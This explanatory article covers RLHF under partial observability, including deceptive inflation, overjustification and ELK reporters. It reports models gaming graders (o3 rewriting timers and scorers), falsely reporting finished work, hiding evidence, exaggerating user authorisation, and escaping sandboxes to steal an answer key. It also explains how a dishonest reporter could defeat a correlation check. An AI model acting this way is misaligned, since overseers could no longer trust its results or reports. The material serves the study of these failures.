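- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs.
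- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J.

A policy with the first fault looks better while causing more overestimation. Overjustification is less obviously bad, since it reduces an error. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour each week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the supervisor better informed about it, but there would be no time to discuss what to do next.

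Their main theorem, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose that the policy RLHF selects is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy doesn't have the highest J_obs. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one. The proof is short:

1. For any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because at least one of the two errors is 0.
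2. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.
3. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for the selected policy.
4. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher, or its average E⁻ lower.
5. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

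Li and colleagues restate this as a bound on the evaluation error, J_obs − J. A worse policy can win only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. In the vault example, replaying the video has a true payoff 82 lower than guarding, but its evaluation error is 99 higher, so it wins by 17. The owner's judgement doesn't have to be perfect, because guarding would win if the video's extra evaluation error were below 82.

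### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues put numbers on their example of an assistant that can hide error messages. The assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now stop, try to install CUDA (software for running calculations on a graphics card) with errors showing, or try with errors hidden. The driver is worth 1 to the user and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt reduces the user's payoff by 5, and hiding the failure reduces it by a further r because the user dislikes it.

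| What happens | True return | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | 1 | Driver installed |
| CUDA installs, with or without hidden errors | 11 | Driver and CUDA installed |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | −4 | Driver installed, CUDA error |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides the error | −4 − r | Driver installed |

The first and last rows produce the same log. Let p_H be the probability that a user who sees this log gives to a hidden failure. The user's estimate is then

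(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A visible failure gets −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it whenever

p_H < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. A user who is 80 per cent sure that the assistant has hidden a failure still rates the log at −3.8, slightly better than the −4 for an honest error message, because the log might have an innocent explanation and the error message rules that out. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, so strong objections to hiding errors do help.

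More suspicion can also cause a different mistake. The next table compares two situations, both with r = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and p_H is 0.5. In the second, it installs successfully 10 per cent of the time and p_H is 0.9.

| After installing the driver | First: J | First: J_obs | Second: J | Second: J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
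| Try, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, RLHF selects a policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, the assistant should stop, because CUDA will probably fail. But stopping produces a log that makes the user suspect a hidden failed attempt, so RLHF selects a policy that makes the attempt visibly, even though it usually fails. This is overjustification.

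Stopping can never have the highest J_obs in this example, as long as CUDA has any chance of installing. Trying to install it while hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a log with a visible success, which the user rates higher. So standard RLHF won't select stopping even when it is the right choice, however trusting or suspicious the user is.

In a second example, the assistant has installed Python and may add NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant produces a long log. Suppose NumPy installs successfully half the time, and the user dislikes seeing the log, which lowers the user's reward by 1. If the user is more than 30 per cent confident that silence means success, RLHF selects an assistant that skips NumPy and lets the user assume it is there. Below 30 per cent, RLHF selects one that produces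 the long log.

The definitions don't always match the ordinary meaning of their names. When the user is 90 per cent confident, the assistant that skips NumPy counts as showing both faults, including overjustification, although it has explained nothing. Its underestimation error is lower because it does no work that the user could underestimate. Neither definition requires intent, so "deceptive" here describes the effect on the user's beliefs.

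### When the algorithm knows what the person believes

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes that the person saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what an algorithm could learn if it knew the person's beliefs exactly. Even then, as with the owner who rates an intact picture 99, one rating can fit several sets of values. If u is the value of a kept diamond and v the value of a hidden theft, the rating shows only that

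0.99u + 0.01v = 99

Subtracting 1 from u and adding 99 to v never changes the rating, so the same rating also fits an owner who values the diamond at 98 and the theft at 198. An algorithm with a perfect model of the owner's beliefs could therefore still learn the wrong values and fake the picture.

In the general theorem, the person's beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each series of observations and a column for each sequence of states. Multiplying B by the returns G gives the person's estimates. The *kernel* of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that doesn't affect any of the estimates. A second matrix, Γ, adds up the values of individual states to give the returns of whole sequences, and its *image*, im Γ, contains all the returns that can arise this way. Feedback determines the true returns up to an added constant and any element of the overlap between ker B and im Γ,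 which Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*.

Outcomes that look alike don't always leave an ambiguity. In the vault example, the owner's rating of a suspicious picture adds a second equation, which can remove the ambiguity. Requiring returns to be sums of state values can also help, because a state hidden in one sequence may be identifiable from others. In the NumPy example, this requirement removes the ambiguity completely.

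In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors. If the user thinks both cases are equally likely, an algorithm could still add 100 to the value of one and subtract 100 from the other without contradicting any feedback. If it adds the 100 to the case with hidden errors, the assistant will learn to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person whose beliefs were available to the algorithm. They trained a reward model on the person's choices and then calculated the best policy for that model. They repeated each run ten times and got the same result each time.

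| Task and chance of success | What the person thinks a silent log means | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Tries, showing errors | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% | Skips NumPy | Installs it quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Produces the long log | Installs it quietly (best) |

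Modelling the person's limited view gave the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard RLHF gave it in none. But the theory explains only the two NumPy successes. An ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. They also prove that some values consistent with the feedback can lead to policies even worse than the one that maximises J_obs. Where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

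Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model beliefs about *features*, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, because real people don't have beliefs about every detail of a long sequence of states. Suppose this is the only feature the owner cares about. If the owner believes to degree 0.99 that the diamond is in the vault and gives a rating of 99, they must value its presence at 100. A hidden theft has a value of 0 because the diamond is gone. This removes the ambiguity, since the model no longer allows for an owner who just likes the picture.

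In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features that people believe they see. If the owner also cares whether the camera works, but never sees anything that raises doubts about it, we can't learn from their feedback how much they care about it.

Using the method also requires knowing which features each outcome really has. In a hidden theft, the owner can't tell that the diamond is gone, so someone or something else must. Lang and Forré propose adapting large pretrained models to supply these features, but their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

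A similar problem affects individual training steps. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) imagine asking a model what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study may exist, or the researcher may be made up. Even if the model has documents that settle this, checking its answer may take the supervisor too much work. The supervisor then sees the same plausible answer in both cases and gives the same reward, so the expected change to the model is the same.

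Mason and Anand conclude that no algorithm can learn from such a supervisor to answer in the first case and abstain in the second. This seems too strong, because the model might learn the difference from other questions that the supervisor can check, and apply it here. They do show that the model can't learn the difference from the two unchecked cases. They also limit their result to supervision of a model in use, where each check has to be quick, and don't apply it to annotators who can spend as long as they need on each training example.

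### Where faking stops paying

Theorem 4.5 describes the policy that maximises J_obs, which actual training may never find. The theorem applies only when that policy is not truly the best, and it doesn't establish how often this happens. Experiments have produced models that mislead their evaluators, but we can't predict from the theory alone how common such models will be.

The theory makes some generous assumptions about people, such as that they calculate average returns from their beliefs and choose accordingly. Lang and colleagues expect real judgements to cause problems at least as bad as those the theory predicts. The theory also leaves out systems that report their own results, such as an AI that manages somebody's savings and tells them the money is growing.

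If a person knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. This is unrealistic because few people could describe a trained system's policy, and training keeps changing it.

Faking also has to be possible. Under the early limit in the apricot example, the AI can't reach any of the easier rewards. Even without a limit, faking may be harder than doing the task. For example, building a convincing mechanical apricot is harder than buying a real one.

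A system that learns by trial and error has to fake an outcome at least once before a reward can reinforce the faking. If the SmartVault learned this way and replayed a video by chance once in a million episodes, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in 10,000 episodes of training. But the SmartVault uses a predictor to search through plans, so it could choose a fake that it has never carried out.

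Owners can also make faking less rewarding. Li and colleagues add a monitor that reads the full record of the system's actions and is rewarded for pointing out deception, and a verifier that checks the monitor's claims. The system is penalized for each deception the verifier confirms. In the vault, if the monitor exposed every replay, a penalty above 17 would make guarding more rewarding than faking, compared with 1,700 when only one replay in a hundred is exposed. The penalty in their theorem must exceed the fake's extra evaluation error, which is 99 here, so it would be more than enough.

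The verifier can make some mistakes, as long as they are too small to make a false claim score better than a true one and the penalties stay large enough. But the record has to contain evidence that the monitor and verifier can recognise. They might easily spot a command to replay a video but miss a harmless-looking series of actions that corrupts the camera through unknown physics.

Waiting before giving feedback may help with mistakes that people discover later, but it doesn't help with a fake that no one ever discovers. *RLHS* (2025) addresses cases where people misjudge how an AI's advice will affect them later, and proposes feedback that takes the consequences into account. For example, an owner who rates the vault after trying to sell the diamond will notice a replica that the camera missed.

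Penalising every change to what people see would go too far. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that even an assistant acting in the user's interests can have reasons to interfere with observations. For example, it might suppress harmless warnings so that the user notices the one that matters. This can tell the user something only the assistant knows, but it also destroys information the user might have needed.

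Faking may become harder to deter as systems gain more ways to act. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Suppose two aspects of a job matter equally, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and evaluators measure only one. A system that gives equal weight to the evaluation and to what its owner wants will spend 80 per cent of its effort on the measured aspect, rather than 50 per cent. The owner loses only about 5 per cent of the possible quality, so this kind of neglect can be much less harmful than the theft of a diamond.

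Wang and Huang argue that evaluation covers a smaller share of a system's work as the system gets more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If every tool and every pair needs its own check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the needed checks with 10 tools, but only 10 per cent with 100. This argument depends on each pair needing a separate check, but a good test of the final result might cover many pairs at once. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to damaging the evaluation itself, but their analysis of this is only partial.

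Arbital suggests widening the AI's range of action in stages and, during the early stages, giving it an extra signal whenever it has earned a reward without a real apricot. The trainers then switch the signal off and see whether the AI uses its new abilities to supply apricots or to fake them. Yudkowsky thought this worth trying but suspected that the AI might learn only to avoid tampering with the reward button on its own, and might stop supplying apricots if somebody else tampered with it. Good behaviour in the early stages is also not guaranteed to last. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about honesty, that no training strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

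## What AI systems have done when only the visible result was rewarded

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They had no formula for a good grasp, so they asked people to compare short video clips and trained the system on their choices. The system learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball. From the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding the ball, and people couldn't judge depth well enough to see that it wasn't. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge.

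A system could come to do this in at least three ways. It may have found a shortcut, a movement that earns good ratings even though the system doesn't represent whether the hand is holding the ball. It may represent the truth and hide it. Or it may have made a mistake that people didn't notice, so their feedback reinforced it. A reinforced mistake can become a shortcut, and that probably happened here. The hand presumably passed in front of the ball by chance, somebody liked the clip, and training reinforced the movement in a system that had no representation of cameras or people.

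### Wrong answers that more people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models, using human judges who were paid more for correct judgments. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Each of 35 judges had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests.

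The models trained on cheaper substitutes for these judges' verdicts, because the verdicts themselves would have cost too much. For the questions, a second model imitated human judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot replies in general. For the programs, the substitute was whether the program passed the two simplest tests in a much larger set, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests.

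| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

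The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to harder questions.

The models made up evidence even before this training, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the evidence they made up afterwards was more convincing. One model backed a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The models' programs also became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests.

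This looks mostly like mistakes that feedback rewarded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, its answers improved and its mistakes fooled people far less often. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. This could be because the models didn't represent their wrong answers as wrong. But the detector may also have picked up something specific to the deliberately trained model, so the result is inconclusive.

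The models were small, and the judges had little time. With an hour per answer, the judges might have caught many more mistakes, though people who rate chatbots often spend even less time than these judges.

### Programs that change their own marks

More recent models have interfered with the scoring itself. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, describes its tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The models worked on programming and AI research tasks, and a program scored the results.

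In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. The scorer checked whether the answer was right and how long it took. o3's program found the correct answer the scorer had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing, so the program seemed correct and almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 changed how the computer compared two answers so any answer counted as a match. In a third, it replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success.

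o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set it did so more than 43 times as often, or in about 30 per cent of runs, and on one task it cheated every time. METR suggests that this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the second set, although those tasks may also have been harder. The rates are for an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released one.

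At least some of these shortcuts seem to come from systems that represent the truth. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program was what the user intended, it answered "no" every time, though it reliably answered "yes" on some other tasks. An answer given afterwards is weak evidence about what the model represented while it was working. But METR also arranged for OpenAI to search 2,752 of o3's past responses for signs of cheating, and in the flagged cases the model's private reasoning closely matched the strategy it described in its output.

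o3 also made little attempt to hide what it was doing. Its comments in the code for the fast program explained how it recognised the scorer and skipped the work. Anybody who read the program could find this out, but the scorer only looked at the answer and the time. A system can therefore represent the truth, write it down and still earn a false score, simply because nobody reads what it wrote.

Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR tried four extra instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when told not to. When the task was presented as research with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs, although it may have realized that the story was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks could also earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

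*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reached a similar conclusion using an adapted version of METR's test and several other scenarios. Of the five models compared, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. One of the five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged the results, which makes the exact rates less reliable.

Some of the cheating looks more like habit than planning. In a task based on programming contests, models often wrote code to read the answers from their files, but the files contained none. METR counted this as cheating because the models may have learned it in training, where looking for answers had sometimes earned a reward. METR's scores never served as rewards, so the models must have learned to cheat before METR tested them.

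Newer models have used similar methods. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest, describes two cases from spring 2026 involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model made a program look faster by moving the work to a part that wasn't timed. In the other, it had to build a forecasting model and trained that model on the grader's test data.

### Misread rules and false reports

Apparent cheating is sometimes partly a dispute about the rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra played chess against a very strong program. Astra was told that the game would test "your ability" to play. It secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Its final report never mentioned the engine, so a reader would have thought Astra was a brilliant player.

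Hoang then added a definition of the model's own ability as what it could work out by its own reasoning. Astra didn't use the engine in any of the next five games. Astra seems to have counted the tools it could reach as part of its ability, which is not an absurd reading for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. The report should still have mentioned the engine, since anyone interested in the result would want to know about it. But this reading makes the omission weaker evidence of concealment, because a player who thinks an engine is allowed may see no need to mention it.

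Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, gave false reports of its own work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested it in environments built to offer an easy chance to cheat. It cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. In some of these cases, Fable's description of its solution sounded so innocent that peralice at first suspected a grader error, but the code contained different numbers from the ones Fable had reported, and the differences changed what the solution did.

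After reading these reports, a researcher nearly cleared runs that the graders had rightly flagged. Some of the reports could have been honest mistakes, since models do make mistakes about their own work, but such mistakes are as likely to make honest work look bad as to make cheating look honest. If Anthropic's training rewarded such reports, people would have been rewarding the description of the solution without checking the solution.

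peralice also added one sentence to the instructions in an environment where Fable often cheated, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence only reduced it from 57 to 53 per cent. To cheat selectively like this, Fable 5.2 must in some way distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution. It doesn't follow that it was trying to deceive the testers, because the sentence may also have worked like Hoang's definition and made clear that how it solved the task mattered. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

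A clearer case of hiding comes from the tests behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that an internal OpenAI model was told to use a particular piece of software, but got its result another way and added code that erased the evidence. It's difficult to see why a system would do that unless it represented what the evidence would show. The same article reports that METR's researchers didn't think any of the models could hide evidence of going rogue on a large scale.

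Many cases fall between an honest mistake and concealment. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a finding that 72 per cent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. The researcher who found this thinks models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Such a model may correctly describe what it did but be wrong, or conveniently vague, about whether the user would accept it.

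False claims of finished work may be getting less common. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the company's earlier models to say it had completed a task when it hadn't. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use of the model still caught it getting around safety checks, sometimes by exaggerating what a user had authorised. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses.

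### What cheatable tasks teach a model

Developers have found the same problem when training commercial models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. Some other training tasks had mentioned one, and the model had apparently learned to address a reviewer in every case. This suggests a habit that had spread too far rather than an attempt to deceive, since there was no reviewer to read the notes.

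Mythos Preview also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty, by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats to its answers. Honest people admit what they are unsure of, so caveats are a reasonable sign of honesty until training rewards them, as it did here.

In April, Anthropic paused other changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems such as being broken or letting models cheat. Automated monitors had already flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so models kept training on those tasks.

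In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that they knew were open to cheating, then put it in simulated situations based on recent security incidents. The model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

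The model's reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader. Confusion doesn't explain its behaviour well, because in one simulation it attacked another organisation's systems after describing them as real. But it seemed to behave well when there was no obvious grader, or when it had nothing to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

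This experiment shows what can happen when a model trains on a much higher share of cheatable tasks than ordinary training contains. All the attacks took place in simulations where another AI model played the part of the outside world. Anthropic found that its released models behaved much better in the same simulations.

### Fakes that somebody noticed

o3's fast program resembles the SmartVault quite closely. The scorer had two checks, and both gave the results that an excellent program would have given. As in the vault, a system that looked only at those results would have rewarded the fake.

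A person could discover o3's cheating by looking at the program, whereas the vault's owner has no such second check. Understanding how o3 had cheated required no new physics, and the "almost infinitely fast" running time was itself suspicious. METR notes that the code from such runs usually fails in ways obvious to anyone who reads or tries to use it. These cases therefore support the theory that rewarding appearances encourages fakes, but they can't be used to estimate how many fakes go unnoticed, for the same reason that exposed human frauds can't.

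METR got a little evidence about how much cheating it was missing. It searched one set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, by checking unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. The first method found three cases of cheating and the second found four. Two of these were the same, so METR found five cases in all. If the two methods were independent, the overlap can be used to estimate the total. Checking high scores found two of the four cases found by reading transcripts, which suggests that it found half of all cases. Since it found three, the total would be six, and both methods would have missed one.

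The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and probably too low. Both methods are better at finding blatant cheating, so if one misses a subtle case, the other is likely to miss it too. Cases that neither method could ever find would not affect the overlap.

Models may also behave differently in tests than they do elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings during behavioural tests. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so it's hard to know how far to trust a good result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that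 a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Punishing the cheating that people catch could make the rest harder to find. METR cites OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheat in cleverer ways that a monitor is less able to detect. METR therefore suggests fixing the scoring program when someone finds a way to cheat it, instead of penalising the model. If the obvious cheating stopped, METR would want to look more carefully before concluding that the problem was gone.

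The human judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues tried hard and ran their own tests, but still approved many wrong answers with some confidence. The researchers could measure how often this happened only because other people had already worked out the right answers without a time limit. Developers also train models on questions that nobody has answered yet, where judges would approve a convincing mistake in the same way and nobody would count it as an error.

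## Asking the AI what the sensors do not show

When people can't check a result from outside, they could ask the system that produced it. Christiano and colleagues designed the *reporter* for this purpose. It would draw on the same calculations that the vault's predictor uses to predict any tampering, and learn to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were honest, a faked picture would no longer earn a good rating, and the owner wouldn't have to keep adding cameras to guard against their own AI.

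ARC's analogy with Carmichael numbers gives reason to doubt that the predictor represents a fake in a usable way. Even if it does, developers still have to train the reporter to answer honestly.

The obvious first step is to train the reporter on cases people can judge. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does from the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways anyone would notice. People answer questions about these cases, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers. Developers then hope the reporter will also be honest about cases people can't judge. They can't train it on those cases because people would often supply wrong answers.

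This hope is reasonable. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, and translating that into ordinary language may be the most natural way to answer, though not the only one.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's model that represent the diamond's position and converts them into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

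| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| Training: the thief covers the lens with a photograph, and the tape shows | No | No |
| Later: the thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture perfectly | No | Yes |

If people label every training case correctly, both reporters get a perfect score, so developers can't tell from the score which one they have. If they have the human simulator, the owner is no better off, because the reporter gives a reassuring answer about any plan that would fool a person.

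Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they favor the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and mistake a glass replica for the diamond in ten of them. Training penalizes the direct translator for correctly answering "no" in those ten cases, but it doesn't penalize the human simulator, which predicts the mistake and answers "yes".

Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies for errors in human labels. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. A second AI could point out how the person might be wrong. Trainers could also find and recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in disputed cases. A reporter that learns from fewer examples would help too, since 10,000 correct labels are much easier to collect than a billion. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about these remedies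 and worry more that training could produce the simulator even with perfect labels.

### Better training data

One way to separate the two reporters is to include cases that an observer would get wrong but someone else can label correctly. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator who wants to fake the picture thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the picture is genuine. If the operator labels the case, a reporter that imitates the observer will give the wrong answer.

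A reporter could instead imitate an observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operators' labels at least as well as the direct translator, but would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

AI assistants might help people learn that physics, so that operators could use it in their own tricks. But training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything people would recognise as science. For example, a model that predicts how a protein folds may take much less computing to train than one that can also explain why. Given the same amount of computing, the predictor could then still use physics that the people labelling its cases have not learned.

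A more speculative proposal is to search for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have the labellers adopt it. But the best model for prediction may have no variable for "diamond", so labellers who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know how to label whether the diamond is there.

These objections concern the worst case. Better labels would still expose more fakes, and if no plan ever relied on anything the best-informed labellers didn't know, it wouldn't matter in practice which reporter the owner had.

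### Penalties on size and computing time

Developers could also keep the same data and penalise complexity during training. This might favour the direct translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. But the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor describes the world as fields instead of objects, the entry for "diamond" may be very long, and it could get longer as predictors grow. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator would eventually become the simpler of the two.

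A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up in a predictor with ten trillion variables could be slow, and the human reasoning needed for the training cases might be quite easy. Still, Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that some set of training cases would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

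It might also help to penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's calculation. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether people will see the rip. The penalty fails if the robber first rigs the camera perfectly and only then decides whether to steal. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond, so the penalty favours a reporter that says the diamond is safe.

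In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The prizes went to proposals that overcame every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC then described new counterexamples.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
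|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | It hides a code in answers that nobody can check |
| Penalise sudden changes of answer when the world changes only slightly | If thieves raise a fake screen ever faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses the movement | Small changes inside the predictor may stand for large changes in the world, as when "not" is added to a sentence |
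| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can use | The simulator needs the final picture and the translator doesn't | What people will believe may depend on fewer parts than the truth does |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually better predictors | Each honest reporter needs only a small update to produce the next | A predictor may start using a completely new method, for which simulating people is easier than translating |

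A counterexample of this kind describes a hypothetical predictor. ARC rejects a method if it could fail for even one possible predictor, so a rejected method might still work on most real systems. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that some method works in every case.

### A telltale correlation

A human simulator's answers may each sound reasonable but form an odd pattern when taken together. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Under a typical plan, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened.

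Some plans have a harmless-looking feature, X, such as reading the same place in the computer's memory over and over. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering given X at 49 per cent. People can see X but don't understand what it does, so they still put the chance at 1 per cent.

With X present, the picture therefore shows a diamond about 50 per cent of the time, when people would have expected 2 per cent. The direct translator passes on the predictor's own figures, 49 per cent for tampering and 1 per cent for a safe diamond. The human simulator gets its figures differently:

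1. It takes from the predictor that the picture shows a diamond in about 50 per cent of cases.
2. A person who sees the diamond thinks that either the vault stopped the robber or something has tampered with the camera. Both seemed equally unlikely beforehand, so the person now gives each a probability of about 50 per cent.
3. Half of 50 per cent is 25 per cent, so over all cases with X, the simulator puts tampering at 25 per cent and a safe diamond at 25 per cent.
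4. Either explanation is enough to account for the picture, so the simulator hardly ever reports both.

| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent for the simulator's "both", but that seems to be its share of the cases with X where the diamond looks safe. Those are only half of all cases with X.

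Tampering and a successful defence might not be independent in a real vault, because it might have resources for only one. But whenever the diamond looks safe more often than people expected, the simulator's answers will make the two look more mutually exclusive than the translator's do. Trainers could run the reporter on many cases with X and penalise it for this pattern.

A dishonest reporter could still pass. It would start from the simulator's answers, look for features like X where the correlation between answers would expose it, and adjust the answers until the correlation disappeared. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases with X show a diamond, and the simulator reports tampering in about 250 of these and a safe diamond in about 250 others. The reporter could instead report tampering in 293 and a safe diamond in 293, including 86 where it reports both. Tampering, a safe diamond or both would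 still explain each of the 500 pictures, and the two answers would no longer be correlated, because 29.3 per cent of 29.3 per cent is 8.6 per cent. But the reporter would still be calling the diamond safe in 293 cases, when it is really safe in about 10.

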